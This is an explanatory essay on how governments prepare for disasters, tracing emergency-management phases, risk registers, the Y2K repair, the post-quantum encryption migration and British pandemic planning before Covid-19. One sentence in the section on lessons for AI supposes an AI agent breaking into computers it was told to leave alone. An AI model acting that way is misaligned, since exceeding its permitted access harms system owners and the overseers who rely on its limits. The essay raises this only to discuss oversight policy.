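# Prevention, monitoring and reaction: how governments prepare for technological disruption and catastrophe

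## The phases of emergency management

Emergency management is the part of government that deals with events large enough to kill or injure many people, destroy property over a wide area or stop ordinary services. It covers floods, epidemics, earthquakes, industrial accidents and armed attack, and in recent years several governments have added failures of computer systems and of artificial intelligence (AI). Officials divide the work into phases. The names vary by country, but nearly every government tries to prevent harm, monitors for signs that it is coming and reacts when it arrives.

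Managing river floods involves prevention, monitoring and reaction. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, an entry in an earlier edition of Britain's register of national risks, lists fixed and temporary defences, public warning systems, and local and national response arrangements. The defences are prevention, meaning action before an event that makes it less likely or removes its cause. The UK government has committed £4.2 billion to building and maintaining them in England. The warnings depend on monitoring. The Flood Forecasting Centre (2026) publishes a daily statement that rates the flood risk for that day and the next four, based on how likely a flood is and how much damage it would do. Reaction, which official texts usually call "response", includes boats, road closures and emergency shelters.

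Emergency management also includes preparedness and recovery. Preparedness means setting up in advance the plans, powers, stocks, staff and rehearsals a government needs in order to react. For a flood, that includes having boats in storage and people who know how to use them. Recovery means restoring services afterwards and changing the plans based on what happened.

Dividing emergency management into phases helps keep governments from funding response and overlooking prevention. A planning committee that refuses permission to build on a floodplain and a fire crew that rescues people by boat both save people from drowning, but they work years apart, under different laws and with different budgets.

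### From relief acts to four phases

For most of its history, the US government did little about disasters except help afterwards. *Coping with Catastrophe* (National Academy of Public Administration, 1993) traces federal aid back to 1803, when Congress helped Portsmouth, New Hampshire, after a fire. By 1950 the government had provided aid after more than 100 disasters. This aid came through special acts of Congress, often late and only for selected purposes (Jackman and Beruvides, 2013, *Hazard Mitigation Planning in the United States*). Congress passed the first permanent, general law on disaster aid in 1950. For most of the next two decades, officials worried more about nuclear attack than about weather.

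A series of natural disasters followed, from the Alaskan earthquake of 1964 to Hurricane Agnes in 1972, and Congress responded with corrective laws. According to the academy, these laws made the confusion worse by spreading more programmes across more agencies. State governors had to deal with all those agencies at once, and in 1977 they took up the problem together.

In August 1978 the National Governors' Association adopted a policy calling for an integrated programme of "prevention, mitigation, preparedness, response, and recovery" for emergencies of any kind. Elsewhere the policy leaves out prevention and lists only the other four. The association used the shorter list again in *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979), a guide for governors, and that list became the standard American model.

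President Jimmy Carter's administration meanwhile merged the scattered programmes into a new body, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Carter wanted one agency to run both the programmes that prevent disasters and those that deal with them, so that someone could weigh the cost of one against the other. To avoid opposition, the plan transferred each programme with its existing chiefs still in charge, which one participant compared to baking a cake with the milk still in the bottle and the flour still in the sack.

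The governors had suggested actions for each phase without defining the phases tightly. Working definitions followed in 1985, and Jackman and Beruvides reprint them. For a river town they come to roughly this:

- Mitigation means finding out which streets flood and then reducing the risk, for instance by keeping new houses off the floodplain, the example that Pendleton County, Kentucky, gives its residents.
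- Preparedness means writing a response plan from that assessment, training crews and agreeing with neighbouring counties who will lend pumps.
- Response means carrying out the plan and limiting secondary damage.
- Recovery means getting the power back on and finding people temporary housing. The 1985 definition stops short of reconstruction, which practitioners have since added.

Mitigation is a broader term than prevention because it includes anything that reduces the damage from an event, as well as anything that stops the event. *The Four Phases of Emergency Management*, a public handout, counts buying flood insurance as mitigation, even though insurance does not prevent floods.

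The phases also overlap. After a flood, relief for families turns into recovery, and recovery involves deciding whether to rebuild to a higher standard and who should pay for it. Those decisions are already part of mitigation, which leads to preparing for the next flood. Jackman and Beruvides draw the phases as a circle for this reason. A Vanderbilt University paper, *The "Phases" of Emergency Management*, separates two meanings that people tend to confuse, a phase as a period of time and a phase as a kind of work. The second meaning is safer, because a council that raises its flood wall while it rebuilds is doing prevention work during the recovery period.

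### Later lists

Emergency managers have never fully agreed on the number of phases. In Government Technology's *How Many Phases Are There in Emergency Management, 4 or 5?*, a practitioner reports that most colleagues still say four, while others say five. FEMA now teaches five areas, with prevention listed separately again, in *Five Key Areas of Emergency Management*. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's handbook for managing crises from the centre, arranges eight phases in a "Resilience Cycle", two of which, validation and learning, are additions to an older British model. The UK Health Security Agency also added a validation stage to its own model, which it attributes to lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic (UKHSA, 2025). According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), China's Emergency Response Law has four phases,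 including monitoring.

| List | Prevention | Preparedness | Monitoring | Reaction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Governors' Association, 1979 | Mitigation | Preparedness | No separate phase | Response | Recovery |
| FEMA, current | Prevention, protection, mitigation | Preparedness, as a continuous cycle | No separate phase | Response | Recovery |
| UK government, 2025 | Prevention/mitigation | Preparation; validation and assurance | Anticipation, assessment | Response | Recovery; learning and improvement |
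| China, Emergency Response Law | Prevention and preparedness (one phase) | (same phase) | Monitoring and early warning | Response and rescue | Recovery and reconstruction |

The American lists have no separate phase for monitoring. A 1990 definition quoted by Jackman and Beruvides puts warning systems under preparedness, next to radio networks and operations centres. This does little harm for rivers, since flood agencies know what to measure. With an unfamiliar danger, deciding what to watch and whom to tell is a large part of the work, and it is easy to overlook if the list mentions only equipment. The British entries fit the monitoring column loosely, because anticipation means scanning for new risks and assessment means analysing them, both well before anyone watches a particular river rise.

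"Preparedness" is the most confusing term, especially in writing about AI. Zhang and colleagues use "emergency preparedness" for measures that make a catastrophe less likely, which the table calls prevention. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase for efforts to predict, detect or prevent emergencies, so its definition also covers monitoring. Both definitions leave out preparedness in the older sense, which includes measures like fire escapes.

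### Registers, scenarios and triggers

No government can prepare equally for every danger, so many rank them in a risk register, usually by likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. Likelihood is scored from 1 (below 0.2 per cent) to 5 (above 25 per cent), over five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. Impact is also scored from 1 to 5, based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. River flooding scores 3 for likelihood (1 to 5 per cent) and 4 for impact.

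Those scores refer to a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that if each department chose its own kind of scenario, the ranking might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) stresses that such a scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. Readers who overlook how the scores are defined may conclude from a low score that floods in general are rare, when only very bad ones are.

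A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that, once met, requires or permits a stated action. For example, a council might agree to evacuate the lower town when the river reaches four metres at the bridge gauge. This lets the council debate the decision beforehand rather than during the emergency, with incomplete information. Wasil and colleagues want the US government to write such triggers for AI emergencies. A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough warning time, the interval between the first detectable sign of an event and the point after which action no longer prevents most of the harm. For floods, this can be days on a long, slow river or less than an hour in a steep valley.

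An exercise is a rehearsal of an emergency, on paper or in the field. A county might practise an evacuation and discover, before a real emergency, that nobody has the key to the shelter.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a river that stops rising just below the top of a flood wall. A false alarm is a warning that leads to costly action against an event that does not come or proves mild, such as the evacuation of a town when the river then stays within its banks. The two look the same to anyone who was not at the river, because the town does not flood in either case. People can tell them apart by checking how high the water mark is on the wall, but many other dangers leave no such evidence of how close they came.

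### One hazard or any hazard

The governors of 1978 wanted a single system for attacks, accidents and natural disasters. The main argument for this is efficiency. A flood, a chemical fire and a bombing have different causes, but each can leave people without homes, power or clean water, so governments can use the same shelters and radios to respond. Congress put the idea into law, and the US Code (1994) provides for a preparedness system "for all hazards". The UK government likewise prepares for what it calls common consequences, with national stockpiles and expert response teams that it can use whatever the cause.

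Planning for one named hazard starts from its cause. A flood plan can specify where to build a wall, but a plan for any emergency can't be that specific, so all-hazards planning leans towards reaction. The Scottish Government acknowledges that its guidance deals with consequences more than causes and does not cover prevention in much detail, though it calls prevention a central element. The Vanderbilt paper traces some of the confusion over terms to the unresolved question of whether the all-hazards approach is adequate for homeland security. The same doubt applies to any hazard with unfamiliar consequences. For example, stockpiled tents would not help a country whose payment systems had stopped working.

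### Sudden and slow

A definition of disaster that social scientists have used widely since the 1960s requires an event "concentrated in time and space". This includes a flood but excludes the slow growth in flood risk, which may matter more in the end. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, estimates that 6.3 million properties there are at risk now and that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050.

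The UK government calls the first kind of danger acute and the second chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method, which makes sense because the chance of an event within five years is of little use for assessing a process that is already under way.

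Even so, governments apply the same phases to slow disruptions and sudden disasters. One reason is that a slow disruption also has causes that somebody might remove, signs that somebody can watch, and losses that call for a reaction. Another is that slow dangers feed sudden ones, and officials responsible for a risk on the British register must show how chronic risks such as AI and climate change make acute events worse. The phases still fit slow disruptions imperfectly, because a disruption with no clear start gives governments no obvious point at which to trigger a response. People may still be arguing about prevention when the losses are well advanced, and "recovery" is an awkward word if the old conditions are not coming back.

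### Rival claims on one budget

Governments that spend more on flood walls have less to spend on rescue services. Carter had promised a rational way of comparing such costs. Fifteen years later, in *Coping with Catastrophe*, the academy was still asking how much to invest in mitigation and preparedness as against response and recovery. The report found that emergency management has almost no natural constituency until a disaster happens. It compared this to the lack of interest in baseball in December, an analogy taken from a chapter title in a doctoral thesis on the subject.

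The people who would gain from prevention are often not the people who can carry it out. Jackman and Beruvides quote two policy scholars as saying that in the United States, federal officials have a strong stake in mitigation but little control over it, while the local governments and property owners who control it give it low priority. Federal disaster funding also weakens the local incentive to prevent damage. In 1993 the federal government paid 75 per cent of the cost of responding to a major disaster and could pay all of it in a catastrophe, so a town that had not built a flood wall did not bear the full cost of a flood.

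Successful prevention makes further spending even harder to justify. If a town with a flood wall stays dry, the treasurer who has to fund the wall's repairs may have no way of knowing whether the wall stopped a flood or the town was never in danger. If the council evacuates early and the flood turns out small, residents will remember the night they spent in the gymnasium. Rescue is easier to defend because people see it on camera while the streets are still flooded.

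## The year 2000 computer fault: prevention with a known date

Everyone knew when the year 2000 computer fault, often called Y2K, would start causing trouble, whereas a town may wait decades to learn whether it needed a flood wall. Governments and companies planned backwards from 1 January 2000 and spent enormous sums on repairs. The date passed with little disruption, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

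Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so that 1934 became 34. Subtracting one year from another gave the right answer as long as both fell in the same century. Suppose a pension office pays anyone aged 65 or over and works out ages from the year of birth. For a woman born in 1934, its program computes 99 − 34 = 65 in 1999 and pays her. A year later it computes 00 − 34 = −34 and stops her payments. The same error affects interest calculations. Someone who borrowed $1,000 in 1995 at 5 per cent simple interest owes $250 in interest by 2000, but the bank's program counts 00 − 95 = −95 years and gets −$4,750, as if the bank owed the borrower money.

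The repair was simple in principle. The New York Review of Books described it as finding every two-digit date and converting it to four digits by inserting "19" or "20". Finding the dates was laborious because programmers had buried them in obscure places in all kinds of software. Chips inside other equipment were an even harder problem. The magazine estimated that there were about 50 billion of them worldwide, including in medical devices and factory controls, and said it was nearly impossible to learn how many would misread the date.

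### Organising the repair

In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the fault and urged President Bill Clinton to put an aide in charge of federal work on it. Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, less than two years before 2000 began. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds for federal systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. The council had three tasks, according to the IT Law Wiki: to get federal systems ready, to coordinate with the states and others that help deliver federal services, and to promote action by businesses and foreign governments whose failures could hurt Americans. Its chairman, John Koskinen, set up working groups with each industry for the third task.

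Much of the pressure on agencies and companies came from publicity. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) credits Congressman Stephen Horn, who graded federal agencies' readiness in quarterly report cards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded public companies that the law against misleading investors also covered their Y2K disclosures. It also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness, so it became risky for executives who had done nothing to keep quiet about it.

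Dorobek (1999) reported in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* that the federal government had repaired 99 per cent of its mission-critical systems by November 1999. Agencies were still working on 43 programmes that the White House budget office considered critical to public health, safety and wellbeing. That month Koskinen told Congress that power grids, telephone networks and payment systems would keep working, but warned that "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), based in Washington, coordinated the work abroad under the auspices of the United Nations and with World Bank funding.

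### The night and the failures

The council also prepared for failures on the night itself. It opened an Information Coordination Center, where about 175 to 200 staff watched finance, transport, power, water, telecommunications and health care. Staff marked each sector green by default and could change it to yellow or red if somebody reported trouble. Reports came through the same industry groups that had tracked the repairs since 1998. Many of these groups had never had to report incidents as they happened, and the reporting system had problems in an exercise that December. The centre had no authority to make decisions, but senior agency officials were in the room and could have acted quickly.

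FEMA, the federal emergency agency, put about 800 employees on duty. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at the same time, and in direct contact with FEMA, ahead of a single expected hazard. Many companies kept extra technicians on site, and some utilities switched to manual operation.

Hundreds of things did go wrong. Some Medicare payments, which cover health care for older Americans, were late, and some credit card companies billed customers twice. Several localities had trouble with their 911 emergency lines, and a spy satellite system lost some of its function. The Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, and a nuclear power plant abroad had faults that did not affect safety. Technicians corrected most of the problems quickly, and the Senate committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

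The list is probably incomplete. The committee could not check the incidents firsthand, and it noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report their own failures. On the international centre's website, 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

### Was the money well spent?

The Senate committee estimated American spending at $100 billion, $8.5 billion of it by the federal government, and judged it necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued the opposite since 1999. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) put the worldwide cost at hundreds of billions of dollars and called most of it unproductive or at least misdirected. His later retrospective, *Y2K*, gives "hundreds of billions" for the United States alone, at least double the committee's figure. None of these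 totals is reliable, because firms that replaced old computers got new ones for their money, and it is hard to say how much of that spending should count. *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000), a column published in the first week of January, already argued that the benefits had exceeded the costs.

In *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) argues mainly by comparing countries. Australia spent $12 billion, while some countries did almost nothing and were unaffected. Quiggin calls this clear evidence that people had overstated the risks. If the fault had been as dangerous as the consultants claimed, the countries that ignored it should have suffered.

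One reply is that those countries had fewer computers that could fail. The United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets, and the Senate committee admitted that outsiders knew very little about how far other countries had automated their power or telephone systems. This reply works for poor countries but not for rich ones such as Germany and Japan, which depended heavily on computers and had no serious breakdowns. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury was puzzled by a decision to rate both countries as high risk.

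A better reply for countries like these is that they benefited from repairs others had largely paid for. Nearly every major software company had published instructions for starting the work, and a fix that a supplier develops for an American bank also works in a German one. Multinational companies sped up preparations in the countries where they operated. Latecomers learned from the early starters and made many of their repairs in the last two months of 1999, faster than forecasters had thought possible. If this is right, spending in the leading countries partly explains why little went wrong in the others, and Quiggin's comparison understates the benefits of that spending.

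Another reply to Quiggin is that a country could look unaffected after midnight while its technicians were still dealing with the problem. Some organisations had set their clocks back, which postponed it, and others fixed faults as they appeared. But this reply also supports Quiggin, because if people could fix so much after the date, they did not need to fix all of it before.

Some of the dispute can be settled. The fault was real, since systems did fail, but the forecast for embedded chips was badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999 the expected failure rate was 2 to 3 per cent, which would have meant at least a billion failures among 50 billion chips. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 per cent, or about 500,000 failures. Testing a decent sample earlier might have saved a great deal of money. There is also some agreement that small businesses were right to "fix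 on failure", meaning to wait until something broke. Quiggin notes that an American report reached this conclusion even though it claimed success for the repairs.

It is harder to tell whether the big repairs in banks, pension offices and tax systems were worth their cost. To find out, somebody would have had to run unrepaired copies of those systems with the clock set forward and publish what broke. Engineers did run tests, but Quiggin complains that the results circulated as anecdotes and that almost no peer-reviewed research weighed the costs against the alternatives.

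The two sides are also judging different things, so they could both be right. The committee asked whether the effort was reasonable given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, while Quiggin judged it by the result. Repairing large systems full of dates was probably worthwhile, and much of the remaining work probably was not, but the surviving evidence is not enough to put a dollar figure on either part.

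It is hard to tell whether the Y2K repairs were worth the money, as it is with a flood wall that has stayed dry. But the evidence on Y2K could have been much better, because engineers could set computer clocks forward and test for the fault as often as they liked before the date arrived.

### The same repair without a date

Governments are now making a similar repair to encryption. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, software updates and state secrets depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take too long to solve. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could solve them. Nobody knows when one will exist, but Microsoft and others have warned that it could be within five years (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

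As with Y2K, engineers have to find and replace the old method everywhere it is used, including in products bought from suppliers. But some of the harm may begin long before a quantum computer can break the encryption, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them later, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If a medical record sent in December 2026 has to stay private for 20 years, such a computer built at any time before the end of 2046 could expose it. Waiting for a failure makes no sense, because nobody can take back a message that a spy has already copied, and the failure may not be visible.

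The quantum threat to encryption has no known date, so governments have set their own deadlines. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems establish keys, the step in which two computers agree on a secret code. They have another year for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. The extra year is sensible because an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them once a working quantum computer exists, whereas a forger needs the computer at the time of the forgery. According to The Hacker News (2026), the previous government-wide target was 2035.

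Parts of the order would have been familiar to Koskinen. Each agency had 30 days to name an official to lead the migration and take responsibility for an inventory of the agency's encryption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal standards, must complete a trial on some of its own systems by the end of 2027. In October NIST published the transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan deprecates the two main families of older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, at every approved key size after 2030. NIST wrote that the federal deadlines "leave little margin".

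National security systems follow a separate schedule, described in Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* gives the date set by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

| Who | What has to happen | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | New key establishment in high-value and high-impact systems | 31 December 2030 | White House |
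| US federal agencies | New digital signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 | White House |
| US federal contractors | Compliance with NIST's standards, under a rule still to be made | 31 December 2030 | White House |
| Buyers for US national security systems | Quantum-resistant methods in all new purchases | From 1 January 2027 | Otto |
| UK organisations with high-value data or critical systems | Highest-priority actions finished | 1 January 2031 | KBY Technologies |
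| Canada, Australia and Japan | Milestones for critical government systems | 2028 to 2030 | Coker |

In November 2026 an AI system showed that the new encryption is less certain to work than the four-digit year was. Two of NIST's main replacements, ML-KEM for keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems that appear to be too hard even for quantum computers. These problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November the AI company Anthropic published results found by its unreleased Claude models, including a new quantum attack on some lattice problems.

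The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the standards still stand. The lattices are built from *k* blocks of size *n*. Ignoring less important factors, the attack takes about *n* to the power *p*(*k*) × log *n* steps, where *p*(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed and *n* grows, the number of steps rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by raising *k*, so the speed-up does not apply directly to them. Against the smallest versions of both, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far less computation and are already infeasible.

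CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It still recommends continuing the move to them, because a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far fewer resources than this attack requires. It also advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and build systems in which engineers can quickly swap one method for another. Being able to swap methods matters more here than it did for Y2K, because nobody expected the four-digit year to need repair.

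More warnings followed within days. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI developers had privately told the US National Security Agency about discoveries affecting encryption now in use. On 2 December American agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. The NCSC also called for urgent action but kept its 2031 date. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards. It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections given what AI can now do.

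### What carries over to AI

The administrative side of Y2K preparation carries over well to AI. A government worried about AI failures can put a named official in charge at each agency, list where the agency uses AI, have outsiders grade its readiness and make companies disclose what they know. It can check whether staff could do the work by hand if they had to switch a system off. It can also test early and publish the results. Y2K forecasts about chips were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand until somebody tested enough chips, and predictions about AI could be just as wrong in either direction.

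The repair itself does not transfer to AI systems. Programmers knew exactly what was wrong with a two-digit year and what to replace it with. Nobody has an equally dependable fix for an AI agent that breaks into computers it was told to leave alone, so a deadline for installing one would achieve little. AI systems also change with every new version, so an inventory of them goes out of date, unlike a list of date fields.

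Incentives also differ. A bank that ignored Y2K risked corrupting its own accounts, whereas much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who have no dealings with its developer. Disclosure rules worked in 1999 partly because investors cared whether companies were prepared, and a regulator can't count on that when other people bear the losses.

The Y2K effort was also temporary. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000 and the President's Council closed a month later, because by then the danger had largely passed. A centre that monitors AI would need staff and money every year, with no end date.

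## British pandemic planning before and during Covid-19

No one knows when a pandemic will come, so preparing for one means staying ready for years. Before Covid-19, Britain seemed ready. A pandemic had been at the top of the government's risk registers for a decade, and officials had written a strategy and held exercises. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics, placed the UK second in the world. The virus arrived early in 2020, and by June 2023 there had been more than 225,000 UK deaths involving Covid-19, according to official figures.

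Much of the evidence on what went wrong comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify. Its chair, Baroness Heather Hallett, published her first report, *Module 1*, in July 2024 (Hallett, 2024). She concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and found that a gap in the risk assessment had affected all of its pandemic planning.

### Two scenarios and a gap

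The national risk assessment, the internal document behind the public register, described each danger through a reasonable worst-case scenario. It had only two for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and a new disease modelled on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Hallett gives the assumptions from three successive assessments, in which "casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

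| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | New infectious disease: deaths | New infectious disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 killed more than a thousand times as many people as the new disease in the 2019 assessment, and a little over a quarter as many as the influenza pandemic in the same assessment. The expert committee behind the SARS-like scenario had called such an outbreak likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department still used SARS as its only model. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it implied that a new disease other than influenza would not spread far enough to become a pandemic.

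There was a case for concentrating on influenza. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that influenza was still the biggest predictable threat. Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated emergency planning, from 2016 to 2020. She said the unit lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios.

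Some departments went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, and the history supports her. Two dangerous coronaviruses had already appeared, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, so a third was easy to imagine. It was harder to predict that the third would spread so widely among people without symptoms, which SARS had not done.

The assessments were also falsely reassuring. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan but received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for themselves. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

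### A strategy for coping with the deaths

The UK had one pandemic strategy, which the health department published in 2011, after the 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out to be mild. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, Hallett found that the mild pandemic had "lulled" the country into a false sense of security.

The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those would die if no treatment worked. In a country of 67 million, that means 33.5 million ill and 837,500 dead. Planners were to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

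These numbers depended on an assumption that nobody could stop the spread. According to the strategy, attempts to contain a new virus abroad or in Britain would almost certainly fail, and planners could not rely on local restrictions to buy time. Planners who accept this have reason to prepare hospital beds and mortuaries, but little reason to prepare for mass testing. The government therefore planned to encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives. It would rely on voluntary compliance with official advice and use legal compulsion only as a last resort.

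Epidemiologists distinguish between mitigation, which slows an epidemic so that hospitals can keep up, and suppression, which cuts infections enough to make the epidemic shrink. The strategy expressed doubt about mitigation and did not mention suppression. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, told the Inquiry that it was "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" rather than for preventing one, and that this was a much bigger mistake than choosing to plan for influenza. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy for about 18 months when the virus arrived, which weakens his criticism but does not make it wrong. Whitty accepted that planners had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but said it was sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

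Officials believed that they could adapt the strategy to other diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The National Health Service (NHS) in England had a separate programme for very dangerous infections such as Ebola and MERS. It routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation, but only for small numbers of patients, and its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. At Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling infections, "large scale" meant a few hundred cases, and nobody worked out how to test, trace and isolate people across a whole country.

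The Treasury had no plan for asking everyone to stay at home for months either. George Osborne, who ran it from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had one. The UK government expects its total spending on Covid-19 to exceed £376 billion.

In November 2018, and again a year later, officials noted that the strategy needed a "refresh", though even that would have meant only minor changes. When the pandemic began, ministers abandoned the strategy instead of adapting it. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, described lockdown as an "ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it.

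### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Two exercises in 2016 could have exposed these problems. In February, health officials in London rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. The exercise, called Alice, began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They agreed 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

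The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but it never produced the South Korean paper or planned for quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of the exercise until the Inquiry revealed it in autumn 2022.

More than 950 people from central government, the devolved governments, the NHS, prisons and local emergency partnerships took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. Only 8 of the 42 local partnerships took part. Participants rehearsed four meetings of COBR, the committee that runs the UK government's response to a crisis, in an imagined influenza pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping the virus at the start.

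Even so, Cygnus was useful. During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures for making such decisions. The exercise's report concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. One of its 22 detailed lessons was that hospitals' plans to free beds by moving patients into social care would need much more support from care providers.

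Officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus on a small scale in Exercise Alice, and for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could become a pandemic.

In February 2017, following up on Cygnus, a committee of ministers agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, along with "more radical measures" to control transmission. The committee never met again. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over in March but left both ideas out of its work plan. The board missed its deadline to finish by early 2018, did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and next met on 23 January 2020, when the virus was already spreading in China.

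By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK. The board had drafted an emergency law and done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, but it had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. In Scotland, which tracked its progress separately, 8 of 22 recommendations were incomplete when the pandemic began.

### Staff diverted to Brexit

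Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat prioritised this work and paused all but a few essential other activities. Northern Ireland stopped revising its plans for extra health and care capacity in a pandemic, and the Scottish board cancelled or postponed meetings.

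Ministers at the time replied that Yellowhammer had also helped. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said it had made the UK "match fit", because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could move to pandemic work. Officials had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of medicines.

Both accounts could be true, but neither explains why the readiness board had already missed its deadline before the pause. Hallett concluded that it would not have finished on time in any case. Yellowhammer was an extreme case, but the Cabinet Office regularly moved people off other work to deal with emergencies. One official counted at least 32 such emergencies since 2009. If a government uses the same small team to prepare for future emergencies and respond to current ones, the team will usually put off preparation.

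### Accountability and groupthink

It was hard to say who should have noticed the delay. According to the BBC, a diagram in Hallett's report shows more than 60 boards and bodies with some responsibility for pandemics. Hallett found that they duplicated each other's work and still left gaps. Emma Reed led emergency preparedness, including for pandemics, at the health department from 2018. She told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Hancock said the existence of a board to carry out the lessons of Cygnus had reassured him.

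Part of the problem was a rule that assigned each risk to a lead department. The health department was responsible for pandemics but had no authority over schools, borders or the Treasury. Hallett recommended abolishing this rule for emergencies that affect the whole country and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them, under a committee of senior ministers.

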